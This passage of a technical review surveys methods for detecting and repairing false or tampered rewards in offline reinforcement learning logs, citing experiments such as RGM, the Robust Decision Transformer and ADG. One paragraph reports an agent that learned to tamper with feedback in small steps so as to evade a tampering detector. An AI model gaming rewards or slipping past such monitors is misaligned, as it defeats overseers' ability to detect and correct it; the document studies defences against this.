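For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each interval as one reward value. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) also uses a matrix over intervals but keeps the noisy rewards continuous. Its noise model includes errors that change which policy looks best.

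### When error rates differ between states

A single confusion matrix gives biased corrections if rewards are noisier in some states than in others. Suppose half the records come from states with a 5 percent flip rate and half from states with a 35 percent flip rate, so the pooled estimate is 20 percent. After correction, a true reward of 1 averages 1.25 in the less noisy states and 0.75 in the noisier ones. A learner would then prefer one of two equally good states because its reward sensor is more accurate.

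Wang and colleagues suggest estimating a separate matrix for each state, still by majority vote. This removes the bias if every state has enough readings and most of them are correct. It doesn't help with the shower, where the majority vote gives 1 and the estimated error rate is zero.

Several readings of the same event give stronger evidence than a vote over separate visits, because the true reward can vary between visits. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, found that when error rates vary from item to item, identifying them takes three independent readings of each item, with the same error rates for all three. They studied classification labels, but the mathematics is the same for rewards.

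*InstanT* (2023) outlines the proof that two are too few. Two readings provide only two useful numbers, the share of readings that are 1 and the share of pairs in which both are 1. There are three unknowns: the share of true ones and the two error rates. These two explanations, for example, give the same results until someone takes a third reading:

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
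| Share of events with true reward 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that a true 1 reads 0 | 30% | 40% |
| Chance that a true 0 reads 1 | 30% | 10% |
| Both of two readings are 1 | 29% | 29% |
| Both of two readings are 0 | 29% | 29% |
| All three of three readings are 1 | 18.5% | 17.3% |

Measuring the difference in the last row reliably would take several thousand events. Even then, the data would also fit a version of A in which 70 percent of readings are wrong, because swapping the names of the two true rewards changes nothing observable. Ruling out that version still requires assuming that readings are right more often than wrong.

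The readings must also be independent once the true reward is fixed. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) makes a similar assumption for images with several labels each. It shows that noisy labels for three classes can identify the error rates of one of them, if the other two are independent given its true value. In a reward log, a warehouse robot's weight sensor, camera and barcode scanner might provide three readings of whether it delivered a parcel. If the camera and scanner both fail when the lights go out, the calculation counts their shared error as confirmation and gives wrong error rates.

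### Learning from an expert's behaviour

An expert's choices are indirect evidence about rewards. If a skilled driver keeps taking a road that the log penalises, the penalty may be false. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in an offline method called Reward Gap Minimization (RGM). RGM uses a large log with doubtful rewards and a small set of expert trajectories, and adds a learned correction Δr to each observed reward r̂.

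The method solves two nested problems. Let d^π be the share of time that policy π spends on each state-action pair, with later steps discounted, and let d^E and d^D be the corresponding shares for the expert and the log. D measures the difference between two distributions, and α sets the strength of pessimism:

- Inner problem: choose π to maximise the average of r̂ + Δr under d^π, minus α · D(d^π, d^D).
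- Outer problem: choose Δr to minimise D(d^π, d^E) for the resulting policy.

The method looks for corrections that would make a cautious learner behave like the expert. An offline learner cannot try out policies to measure d^π, so Li and colleagues derive a formula for the ratio of d^π to d^D that uses only logged records. They also train a classifier to distinguish expert records from ordinary ones, and use its output to calculate the ratio of d^E to d^D. If the classifier gives a record an 80 percent chance of being ordinary, that pair is a quarter as common in the expert's behaviour as in the log. Comparing the two ratios shows where the current policy departs from the expert. The final policy imitates the logged actions, giving more weight to those that look better under the corrected rewards.

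They tested RGM on 12 logs of simulated walking and running robots, with one expert trajectory for each robot. To corrupt the rewards, they flipped the signs of half or all of them. On this scale 100 is roughly expert performance:

| Method | True rewards | Half the signs flipped | All signs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGM | 54.1 | 52.0 | 41.9 |
| CQL | 60.5 | 35.5 | −0.3 |
| IQL | 59.8 | 32.0 | 14.0 |
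| TD3+BC | 58.2 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| Behaviour cloning | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.5 |

CQL, IQL and TD3+BC are standard offline algorithms that treat the observed rewards as correct. Behaviour cloning copies the logged actions and ignores rewards. RGM lost only two points when half the reward signs were wrong, but its comparison with the standard algorithms is favourable to RGM because they were not given an expert trajectory. Two imitation methods that used expert data averaged 22.6 and 33.2. With every reward sign flipped, RGM beat behaviour cloning by only 2.4 points. Once there was enough expert data, adding more raised RGM's average, from 51.4 with 10 expert trajectories to 56.5 with 40 and 70.6 with 80.

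RGM's corrections do not reliably show which records are false. In one test on a small grid, the logged reward was 10 at the goal and zero elsewhere, which correctly describes the task. RGM still changed the rewards along the way, so that an agent could reach the goal from most squares by taking the highest immediate reward. A detector that flagged every large correction would have flagged accurate records. Many different reward functions lead to the same expert behaviour, and RGM has to find only one of them.

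In a second grid, the logged rewards penalised both real fires and harmless squares. RGM corrected the penalties that conflicted with the expert's route and kept those on real fires. However, the expert's route gives no direct evidence of whether the penalty on an avoided square is correct, so RGM could leave a false penalty in place far from the route.

The method also assumes that the expert is competent and that the log records the expert's actions correctly. If the expert has a bad habit, RGM will adjust the rewards to favour it. Everitt and colleagues give an example of misrecorded actions. A person moves between two states, and whenever they are in state 2, the agent sees them choose the action for staying there. Half the time they end up in state 1 anyway. They may want to stay but often fail, or they may be trying to leave and succeeding half the time, while a faulty sensor in state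 2 misreports their choice. Both explanations fit the same observations, so an agent that considers sensor faults unlikely will settle in state 2, which may be the worse state. A camera fault could likewise corrupt both the rewards in a log and the expert actions meant to correct them.

### A small set of trusted rewards

Sometimes the designers can vouch for a few rewards directly. Everitt and colleagues prove that one report from a safe state is enough to determine a state's true reward, no matter how many other reports are false. Their example is a robot that returns to the lab, where a supervisor carefully evaluates situations it met elsewhere. Similarly, a person could review selected records in a log using evidence that the original sensor could not affect.

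Trusted rewards can also correct records that nobody reviewed. Comparing trusted rewards with the logged ones gives the error rates directly, so the analyst does not need three readings or a majority of correct ones. This comparison would, for example, distinguish explanation A from explanation B. But the result applies to the rest of the log only if the other records fail in the same way. Accurate rewards in the kitchen are not evidence that rewards in the shower are accurate. A random sample does not exclude any states on purpose, but it can miss rare ones. If one percent of records come from the shower, a random sample of 200 has a 13 percent chance of containing none of them. The rarer the suspected fault, the more records the analyst needs to audit.

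Another option is to train a detector on examples labelled corrupt or clean. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled episodes with and without tampering. In tests on a standard agent whose episodes were not in the training data, it detected every episode with tampering. It also flagged no episodes from an agent trained with true rewards. But when they trained a new agent with a penalty for detected tampering, the agent learned to move the feedback blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84 percent of episodes, and in 46 percent of all episodes it did so without setting off the alarm that would have ended the episode.

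The first test more closely resembles working with an existing log, as long as the agent that produced the log did not train against the same detector. Even then, the log may contain a kind of tampering that does not appear in the labelled examples.

Trusted rewards are also only as reliable as the evidence used to assign them. If a supervisor checks the tomato garden by looking at the picture the bucket has altered, their labels will match the false rewards exactly, and the estimated error rate will be zero.

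## Comparing each logged reward with a learned prediction

An analyst who has only the log can still check whether each reward agrees with the rewards of similar records. The usual method is to train a model to predict the reward from the state and action, then subtract the prediction from the logged reward to get a residual. A large residual makes the record suspect. This method assumes that most rewards in any group of similar records are correct, which the analyst cannot confirm from the log alone.

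### Held-out residuals

A basic version has four steps:

1. Divide the log into five parts.
2. Train a reward model on four parts and predict the rewards in the fifth. Repeat this until every part has had its turn.
3. Subtract each prediction from the observed reward to get the residual e.
4. Scale the residuals by a robust measure of spread, and flag every record whose score exceeds a threshold such as 5.

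A common choice of score is

|e − median(e)| / (1.48 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the residuals from their median. The factor 1.48 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the residuals are normally distributed.

The ordinary standard deviation works less well because false rewards inflate it. Suppose true rewards are close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but 150 of 1,000 records, scattered at random, have a false reward of 5. A model that cannot distinguish these records from the rest predicts the overall mean, 1.6. The residuals then have a standard deviation of 1.43. The false rewards are only 2.4 standard deviations above the prediction, so even a threshold of 3 misses them all. The robust denominator is still about 0.12, which gives them scores above 30.

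Each record needs a prediction from a model that did not train on it, because a flexible model can reproduce its training data. If a reward is wrongly logged as 5, a decision tree grown until every leaf holds one record will predict exactly 5, leaving a residual of zero. A tree trained without that record predicts about 1, based on similar records. Keeping whole episodes together when dividing the log is also safer. If a sensor sticks for 20 steps, the log will contain 20 nearly identical records, and a model trained on some of them will reproduce the fault in its predictions for the others.

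*Detecting Errors in a Numerical Response via any Regression Model* (Zhou, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) notes that a correct value can have a large residual if the model has seen too few similar records to predict well, or if the true value varies widely. To account for both, the paper divides each residual by the sum of two estimates: the spread of predictions among models trained on resampled data, and the typical size of residuals for similar records. In a simulated dataset with 27 errors, this score found 19, while the plain residual found 6. The paper covers regression in general, not reinforcement learning.

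Even when a record is held out, any other false records remain in the training data. In another simulation, Zhou and colleagues set the detection threshold by ranking each score against those of a separate calibration set. They detected about 72 percent of errors of size 3 when the training and calibration data were clean, but about 5 percent when 10 percent of those data were also false. The calibration set then contained large residuals of its own, so a false record no longer looked unusual.

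Filtering removes the most suspicious records, refits the model and repeats with larger removals. The final model is the one that best predicts the whole dataset, including the removed records, because judging models only on the remaining records would make every further removal look like an improvement. In a simple linear problem where 10 percent of the rewards had errors of size 3, filtering raised the score for ranking records by the plain residual from 0.84 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect and random ordering scores about 0.1. For errors of size 1, the score rose only from 0.25 to 0.28.

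### Three false rewards and one false room

Suppose 1,000 records have true rewards near 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and corruption changes three isolated rewards to 5. Each model trains on 800 records, at most three of them false, so it predicts about 1 everywhere. The three false rewards have residuals of about 4 and scores of about 40. A genuine reward would have to be half a unit away from 1 to score 5, which happens less than once in a million records if genuine rewards are normally distributed. The check therefore flags all three false rewards and almost certainly no genuine ones.

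Suppose instead that 100 of the records come from one room, where a fault adds 4 to every reward. About 80 of them are in the training data each time. The model takes the room as an input, learns that rewards there are about 5, and predicts the held-out rewards there to within about 0.1. The check flags none of the 100 false rewards, although each is off by as much as the three it caught before.

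The result would be worse if the fault had not affected ten of the records in that room. A model that predicts the median would still predict about 5, so the check would flag those ten records, the only ones with accurate rewards.

Holding out the entire room would expose the shift, since a model trained on the other rooms would predict 1. But it would also flag any room whose true reward differs from the others'. In the three-room house, a model trained only on the hallway and shower has no data from which to predict 0.9 in the kitchen.

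### Why Bellman residuals are harder to read

Another option is to check the two sides of the Bellman equation against each other. For a given policy, the Bellman residual of a record is

Q(s, a) − [r̂ + γ · Q(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the policy's next action. This number mixes errors in the reward with errors in two value estimates. Let Δ be the error in a Q-value. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that when rewards are correct the residual averages Δ(s, a) − γ · Δ(s′, a′). If the observed reward is too high by c, it becomes

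Δ(s, a) − γ · Δ(s′, a′) − c

In the three-room house, staying in the shower has a true value of 0, but its learned value is 10 because the faulty sensor gives a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman residual is 10 − 9 − 1 = 0. The residual doesn't reveal the false reward because the value estimates were learned from it.

An incomplete log can also give a correct reward a large Bellman residual. Fujimoto and colleagues consider a log with a single transition, in an environment where every true reward and value is zero. The log doesn't record what happens after the next state, so the data don't constrain that state's estimated value. Suppose the estimate is −10 and the first state's value is correctly estimated as 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the residual is 9 even though the logged reward is right. The residual can also be 0 when both value estimates are wrong, as when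 they are 9 for the first state and 10 for the next.

The same problem appeared in their experiments on standard simulated tasks. Value functions trained to minimise the Bellman residual directly had smaller residuals but larger value errors than those trained by the usual iterative method, even with a million transitions collected by the policy being evaluated. None of the rewards were corrupted, but the result means that a small Bellman residual is poor evidence that the quantities used to compute it are accurate.

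A reward model predicts only the immediate reward, so errors in value estimates cannot affect its residuals. This makes it a more direct check than Bellman residuals when only the rewards are in doubt. Bellman residuals also respond to incorrect next states, which a model that predicts rewards from the current state and action would miss.

### The Robust Decision Transformer

*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Robust Decision Transformer, which applies the residual check during policy training. It is based on the Decision Transformer, a neural network that learns to predict the next action in a logged sequence. Each step of the sequence contains a state, an action and a return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. The network learns which actions accompany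 high and low returns, and the user then sets a high return as the target.

In this design, one false reward changes the return-to-go at its own step and at every earlier step in the episode. The error does not spread through the Bellman equation, because the design has no Q-function.

Xu and colleagues train the network to predict rewards as well as actions, using sequences of 20 steps. They randomly blank 10 or 20 percent of the numbers in its internal representation of each input, which makes it less dependent on any one false input. They also give each training target a weight that falls with its prediction error δ:

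w = exp(−β · δ²)

With β = 1, a reward that the network mispredicts by 0.1 keeps 99 percent of its weight, while one it mispredicts by 4 keeps about a ten-millionth. With β = 0.1, the reward mispredicted by 4 would keep 20 percent. In the tests with corrupted rewards, β ranged from 0.1 for one group of tasks to 30 for another.

The program starts replacing suspect rewards halfway through training, at the 50th of 100 passes of 1,000 updates each. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the prediction errors. If a reward's error is far enough above the mean (the threshold was set to 6 in these tests), the program permanently overwrites that reward with the network's prediction and recalculates the returns-to-go.

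Unlike the basic check, this method scores records with a network that is being trained on those same records. The network's input also includes the return-to-go, a sum that contains the reward being checked. The blanking and weighting reduce the risk that the network will reproduce false rewards, but they do not make its predictions independent of the logged rewards.

### What the scores show

The experiments used nine logs: three from simulated walking robots, three from a robot arm in a kitchen and three from a robot hand. Xu and colleagues kept only 10 percent of the walking logs and 1 percent of the hand logs, because corruption does more harm when data are scarce. They then corrupted 30 percent of the rewards, either by redrawing them at random between −30 and 30 or by flipping their signs. They also ran the random test on the full walking logs. Higher scores are better:

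| Method | Nine logs, random rewards | Nine logs, flipped signs | Full walking logs, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 38.9 | 38.9 | 28.7 |
| Robust IQL | 34.7 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 50.9 | 54.7 | 52.3 |
| Robust Decision Transformer | 63.5 | 61.5 | 59.0 |

Robust IQL is a version of the standard algorithm IQL with a training loss that is less sensitive to outliers. It did worse than behaviour cloning on the nine logs with random rewards, but slightly better than the Robust Decision Transformer on the full walking logs. Xu and colleagues note that Robust IQL may need more training on full logs than they gave it, so its lead there may have been larger with more training.

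The ordinary Decision Transformer, which had no defence against corruption, still beat behaviour cloning by at least 12 points. On the nine logs, the three added techniques raised the score by about 13 more points with random rewards and 7 with flipped signs. They also raised the score from 329.5 to 437.6 in a simulated trading task with corrupted rewards, but by only about 3 percent in an electricity-storage task.

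Xu and colleagues tested the parts of their method by adding them one at a time on three tasks. Predicting rewards without any protection lowered performance when rewards were corrupted, because the network trained on false targets. Each of the three techniques improved on that version, but none matched the full method. Weighting helped most, particularly with corrupted rewards, which suggests that more of the benefit comes from discounting suspect records than from repairing them.

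There is less evidence that the method detects corruption well. By the 50th pass, 80 to 90 percent of the actions that the program flagged were corrupted, compared with about 30 percent expected from random flagging. But Xu and colleagues measured this only for actions, and the figure does not account for corrupted actions that the program missed. The scores are therefore evidence that the method learns a good policy, but they do not measure how well it finds false rewards.

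The random errors were also unusually large. Xu and colleagues chose the range of −30 to 30 because smaller random errors did little harm to offline algorithms. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) adopts the same range for the same reason. Large errors are reasonable for testing robustness, but they are also the easiest to detect, so detection may be less successful with small errors, such as those from a sensor that reads half a unit too high.

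### Later additions

Besides large residuals, disagreement among several Q-functions can indicate an inconsistent record. Ye and colleagues (2023) used this disagreement to give suspect records less weight. In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to estimate the noise in each record and repair the logs before training. When states, actions and rewards all contained random errors, this repair raised the Robust Decision Transformer's average score from 51.8 to 55.7. In the same paper, sequence models performed badly when corrupted states were deleted, because the gaps broke up the trajectories. An analyst who suspects only the reward can avoid these gaps by keeping the state and action and masking the reward.

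In robot learning, *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) gives less weight to records in which an action has atypical consequences. When several kinds of corruption were combined, ordinary training lost 12.9 and 17.8 percentage points on two benchmarks, while the weighted version lost 6.8 and 9.8. The errors were in actions and labels, and some trajectories were cut short, so the experiment did not test false rewards.

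In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) object that corrupted data may not look uncertain or inconsistent. This objection applies to the room where every reward is too high by 4. They leave the log unchanged and modify the optimiser to favour networks whose loss stays low when their parameters change slightly. This raised IQL's average score from 34.5 to 44.4 with random corruption of 30 percent of the data. They tested false observations and mixtures of errors, but not false rewards alone.

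### Clusters of transitions

A detector can also look for unusual combinations of state, action, next state and reward without predicting any of them. *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2024) treats each transition as a point in space and groups about 25,000 attack-free transitions into as many as 1,024 clusters. A cluster's radius is the average distance of its members from its centre. The detector flags a new transition if it is farther from the nearest centre than that cluster's radius.

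Checking whole transitions reveals errors that checking each value separately would miss. In one example, an attacker misleads an agent in a small maze about which square it has moved to. The false square is a normal position, but the agent could not have reached it with the move it made. Similarly, a reward of 1 may be common in a log but impossible for a particular action.

Majadas and colleagues tested the method on live episodes with altered states, not on corrupted rewards or fixed logs. With 1,024 clusters, accuracy ranged from 84 to 100 percent in a grid world, depending on the attack, but only from 61 to 80 percent in Mountain Car, where a small change to the state can mislead the agent. The method flagged some genuine transitions because successful attacks had driven the agent into places that were rare in the reference data. The radius can also cause false alarms because it is the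 average distance of a cluster's members from its centre, so some members lie outside it unless all are equally far from the centre.

The detector needs attack-free data, which is a serious obstacle for an analyst whose only log may be corrupted. If the analyst built the clusters from that log, thousands of identical false readings from the shower would form their own tight cluster, and the detector would classify them as normal.

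### Variance across environments

Bouhaddi and Adi (2023), in *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a test for an agent that trains in several environments. They divide the variance of the observed rewards across environments by the variance expected without an attack. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, they conclude that the rewards are poisoned. They reason that an attacker cannot alter every reward in every environment, so a partial attack will increase the differences between environments.

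Suppose the expected rewards in five environments are 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and 1.1, with a variance of 0.005. Raising one of the middle rewards to 3 increases the variance to 0.805, or 161 times the original. Raising all five by 2 leaves the variance unchanged, so the test can't detect the change. An analyst who knows the expected rewards could detect both attacks and identify the affected environments by subtracting the expected rewards from the observed ones.

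The method is designed for online training, and Bouhaddi and Adi leave all experiments to future work. Applying it to a log would require trustworthy expected rewards and records from several comparable environments. Even then, a high ratio would not show which records are false.

### Where residual checks fail

A residual check's ability to find systematic corruption depends more on how the false records are distributed than on the overall contamination rate. If 30 percent of rewards are wrong but scattered, the model can still learn from similar records, most of which are correct. But it learns the false value when the wrong records make up every record of one state-action pair, even if they are only 0.5 percent of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues' attacker causes this problem by concentrating changes on the rarest pair, as does a tampering agent that keeps returning to the same state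 with an inflated reward.

Rare but genuine high rewards cause false alarms. If a robot reaches its goal three times in 1,000 records, a model with so few examples of success may predict a reward near zero, and the check will flag all three successes. The Robust Decision Transformer could then overwrite their rewards and erase the evidence of the robot's goal. Zhou and colleagues' adjustment reduces this risk by lowering scores where data are scarce, but it also lowers the scores of false rewards there.

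Sparse rewards can make the scoring formula fail. When 99 percent of rewards are zero and the model predicts zero for every record, the MAD is also zero, and every genuine nonzero reward gets an infinite score. Setting a minimum spread avoids the division by zero but does not help find missing rewards. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, but the model cannot recognise the goal and predicts 0.01 everywhere. A recorded success has a residual of 0.99, while a success that the sensor wrongly recorded as 0 has a residual of only −0.01.

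The Robust Decision Transformer did well on the kitchen tasks, where rewards are sparse, but this does not show that it restored the corrupted rewards. Xu and colleagues found that in these tasks the Decision Transformer relies less on returns-to-go and more on the history of states and actions. It can therefore choose good actions even if many rewards remain wrong.

This check depends on the model predicting correct rewards better than corrupted ones, and overfitting removes that difference. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an example from language-model training. The experimenters replaced some correct answers to mathematics problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, and rewarded the model for matching them. A Llama model's training rewards were nearly identical at every level of corruption, because it learned the wrong answers almost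 as fast as the right ones. A check based on how well the model fitted its training data would have had little basis for telling them apart.

Stopping training early can help, but it is hard to know when to stop. When the Robust Decision Transformer was tested on corrupted actions, few of the actions flagged early in training were actually corrupted, so replacement had to start later. Liu and colleagues saw the opposite trend with a diffusion detector trained on a standard loss, which found some corrupted records at first but soon overfitted to them. In both experiments, the researchers could track accuracy because they knew which records they had corrupted, which is not possible with a log whose errors are unknown.

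## Finding and repairing corrupted records with diffusion models

A corrupted reward can look plausible for its own state and action but odd alongside the steps before and after it. Diffusion models can detect such mismatches because they learn what sequences of steps in a log usually look like. Liu and colleagues' Ambient Diffusion-Guided Dataset Recovery (ADG) uses one diffusion model to find suspect records and a second to rewrite them.

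### What a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes an example x from the dataset, adds random noise ε and has the network estimate ε from the result. At noise level k, the noisy version is

x_k = √ᾱ_k · x + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε

where ᾱ_k falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level towards 0 at the highest. Suppose every reward in a log is 1 and ᾱ_k is 0.64. If ε happens to be 0.5, the noisy reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. A network that has learned that rewards are always 1 can work backwards to (1.1 − 0.8) / 0.6 = 0.5.

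Several different examples in a real log could have produced the same noisy version. The network's best estimate is then an average of those examples, weighted by how likely each one is. To estimate well, the network has to learn which values are common and which occur together.

The same network can check a record that has no added noise. In the example, a logged reward of 1 enters the network as 0.8, and the predicted noise is (0.8 − 0.8) / 0.6 = 0. A logged reward of 4 enters as 3.2, and the predicted noise is (3.2 − 0.8) / 0.6 = 4. The larger the predicted noise, the less the record resembles the training data.

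This check needs a network trained on accurate records, which an analyst with a single, possibly corrupted log doesn't have. *RDDPM* (2025) describes the same problem in factory inspection, where a diffusion model is meant to turn a picture of a damaged carpet or bottle into a picture of an undamaged one, so that the difference reveals the defect. The standard model failed when 20 percent of its training pictures contained defects. *RDDPM* uses a training loss that is less sensitive to outliers, while ADG restricts the noise levels used in training.

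### Stage one: training on heavily blurred records

Adding noise to clean and corrupted records makes them harder to tell apart. ADG uses 100 noise levels and trains its first network, the detector, only at level 30 and above. At those levels, a corrupted record should look much like a clean one with slightly more noise, so it barely distorts what the detector learns.

Liu and colleagues measure the remaining difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If corruption adds normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 to a number, the divergence between its clean and corrupted versions is 1.14 at ᾱ = 0.99 and 0.012 at ᾱ = 0.5. They prove that enough noise brings the divergence below any chosen limit. They assume, but do not prove, that a small enough divergence lets the network learn as well as it would from clean data.

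The idea comes from image generation. In *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025), Daras, Klivans and colleagues choose the noise level with a classifier trained on images labelled clean or corrupted. They add noise until the classifier can barely tell them apart, and use the corrupted images only above that level. ADG has no labels, so its user sets a single level by hand for all records. If the level is too low, the corrupted records still stand out and the network learns them. If it is too high, the noise also hides the detail needed to recognise an error.

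Liu and colleagues compared this training with ordinary training on a kitchen log and a robot-hand log, both with corrupted states. The detector trained the ordinary way soon overfitted to the corrupted records and began to miss them. Starting at level 30 gave the lowest miss rate, lower than starting at level 15 or 50.

The small size of the logs probably contributed. The kitchen log has only 3,680 records, and diffusion models memorise small datasets sooner. Both *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) and *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) found that the training time before memorisation begins grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Training on a log one tenth as large would therefore have to stop in about a tenth of the time to avoid memorisation.

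### Stage two: scoring the middle of a window

The detector examines 11 consecutive steps at a time but scores only the middle one. The score is the sum of the squares of the noise it predicts for that record:

e = ‖ε̂_middle‖²

ADG rescales the scores to a range of 0 to 1 and flags every record above 0.20. In tests on a walking-robot log, the detector did much worse when given one step at a time than when also given the surrounding steps, and its performance levelled off at windows of about seven steps.

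To decide which noise level to use for scoring, Liu and colleagues derive a signal-to-noise ratio. It compares the extra score that corruption causes with the score a clean record gets from the network's own errors:

SNR = ι² · ᾱ_k / ((1 − ᾱ_k) · σ²)

Here ι is the standard deviation of the corruption and σ that of the network's prediction error. If the two are equal, the ratio is 1.78 at ᾱ = 0.64 and 0.25 at ᾱ = 0.2. Lower noise is better, but the detector was not trained below level 30, so ADG scores records at that level. The argument assumes that the prediction error is the same at every level and that the corruption is normally distributed.

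If the rescaling is linear, the most extreme record in the log determines which raw score corresponds to the 0.20 threshold. Because scores are squared, if one reward in the log is wrong by 30, a reward wrong by 10 would score only about 0.11, which is below the threshold.

### Stage three: rewriting the flagged records

A second network, the denoiser, trains in the ordinary way at all noise levels, but only on the unflagged records. ADG then runs each flagged window through the denoiser, which removes noise in small steps, and replaces the window's middle record with its denoised version. Any offline algorithm can train on the repaired log. On one walking-robot log, the three stages took 47 minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with almost four hours to train the standard algorithm IQL.

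Liu and colleagues also tried a single network for both finding and repairing corrupted records. It usually improved on the corrupted log but did worse than two separate networks, probably because the two training losses interfered with each other.

The threshold affects both networks. A low threshold causes ADG to rewrite many accurate records and leaves the denoiser with little training data, while a high threshold lets corrupted records into that data. On the walking-robot log, a threshold of 0.20 gave the best result. But Liu and colleagues judged this by comparing the repaired log with the original, which an analyst with a real corrupted log cannot do.

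A repaired reward is the network's estimate of the usual reward in such a window, not a recovered reading, but ADG puts it back in the log and treats it like the unflagged records. In *Ambient Dataloops*, Rodriguez-Munoz, Daspit and colleagues (2026) are more cautious with images and protein structures. They remove only part of the noise in each round, then retrain the model on the results, treating them as still somewhat noisy. They also acknowledge that processing cannot add information about the underlying distribution that the original data lacked, and that too many rounds can worsen performance.

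### What repair achieved

Liu and colleagues tested ADG on 12 logs: three from walking robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, the same three cut to 10 percent of their size, three from the Kitchen robot-arm tasks, and three from the Adroit robot hand cut to 1 percent of their size. They corrupted 30 percent of the records and ran every experiment with four random seeds.

Some tests corrupted only states, while others corrupted states, actions and rewards together. The random errors shifted each state and action value by up to one standard deviation and replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. In the adversarial tests, an optimiser chose the state and action errors that most reduced the values predicted by a trained Q-function, and the affected rewards had their signs flipped. The table gives the average score before and after repair:

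| Algorithm | Random errors, states | Random errors, all three | Adversarial errors, states | Adversarial errors, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 → 15.4 | 0.9 → 10.2 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 0.8 → 9.5 |
| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 33.6 → 42.0 |
| Robust IQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 27.5 → 39.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.0 → 58.3 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 |
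| Robust Decision Transformer | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 55.7 | 51.3 → 57.6 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

Repairing the log raised every average score. The paper's percentages can mislead, because CQL improved by more than 1,000 percent but only went from 0.9 to 10.2, which is still a poor score. In most of the tests, repairing the log helped an ordinary algorithm more than switching to its robust version did. For example, IQL on a repaired log beat Robust IQL on the corrupted one in all four columns.

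The exception is the test with random errors in all three elements, where the Decision Transformer scored 41.0 after repair and the Robust Decision Transformer scored 51.8 without it. The robust version gives less weight to suspect rewards and replaces them during training. Repair also helped it least in this test, raising its score on six of the 12 logs and lowering it on the other six, although several of these differences were small compared with the variation between seeds.

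Most of the Decision Transformer's shortfall came from the robot hand. After repair, it averaged 95.4 on the three hand logs when only states had random errors, but 43.5 when actions and rewards had them too. False rewards left after the repair could explain the gap, since this algorithm relies on sums of rewards, but false actions could also explain it. The experiment does not separate the two.

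### Why deleting the bad records often did worse

Liu and colleagues tested how well deleting corrupted records works when detection is perfect, by removing exactly the records they had altered from the walking-robot logs with corrupted states. The standard algorithms still performed worse than they had on clean data, particularly on the smaller logs. ADG did about as well as this perfect deletion for CQL, IQL and Robust IQL, and much better for the two Decision Transformers.

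Deleting corrupted states also discards accurate data, because each state appears in two transitions, as the end of one and the start of the next. If 30 percent of states are wrong at random, an algorithm that learns from single transitions keeps only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of them, since both states in a transition must be accurate. An algorithm that learns from unbroken sequences of 20 steps loses nearly all its data, because the chance that all 20 are intact is 0.7²⁰, or about one in 1,250.

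In a second comparison, Liu and colleagues deleted the records that ADG flagged. This did not consistently help IQL or Robust IQL, and neither did using a stricter threshold of 0.10. They then also deleted the corrupted records that the detector had missed, and repair still did better. This last test was not quite perfect deletion, because it also removed accurate records that the detector had wrongly flagged.

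Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, found that leaving out flawed data did similar harm in robot imitation, where the data are demonstrations without rewards. They had 50 smooth routes through a maze and 5,000 jerky ones. A policy trained on the smooth routes alone reached the goal in 57.5 percent of trials. Adding the jerky routes only at high noise levels, where the network learns the overall path and not the fine movements, raised this to 99.5 percent without making the robot's movements less smooth.

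The case against deletion is weaker when only rewards are wrong, because masking a reward keeps the sequence intact. The reward is still lost, which matters most when it was one of the few recorded for an important action.

### Rewards alone are untested

None of Liu and colleagues' experiments corrupts only the rewards. Their comparison of miss rates under different training methods also used corrupted states. The results therefore do not show how many tampered rewards ADG would find in an otherwise accurate log.

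The method may perform worse when only the reward is corrupted, because its score adds up the predicted noise for every number in a record. In the half-cheetah task, a walking-robot simulation, a record has 17 numbers for the state, six for the action and one for the reward. If only the reward is wrong, one number contributes to the signal, but all 24 still contribute prediction error. By Liu and colleagues' formula, the signal-to-noise ratio is then 24 times smaller than when the whole record is corrupted, for an error of the same size. Very large false rewards could still be detectable.

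An analyst could score the reward's predicted noise separately, which would remove most of this disadvantage. Rewriting only the reward would also make sense, because ADG replaces the whole middle record, so when it finds a false reward it also changes a correct state and action.

Liu and colleagues say sparse rewards may be another weakness, because an 11-step window may miss long-range dependencies. If a robot is rewarded only for finishing a task, the evidence that it earned the reward may lie 50 steps earlier. The detector's window would then contain a rare, large reward and nothing to explain it.

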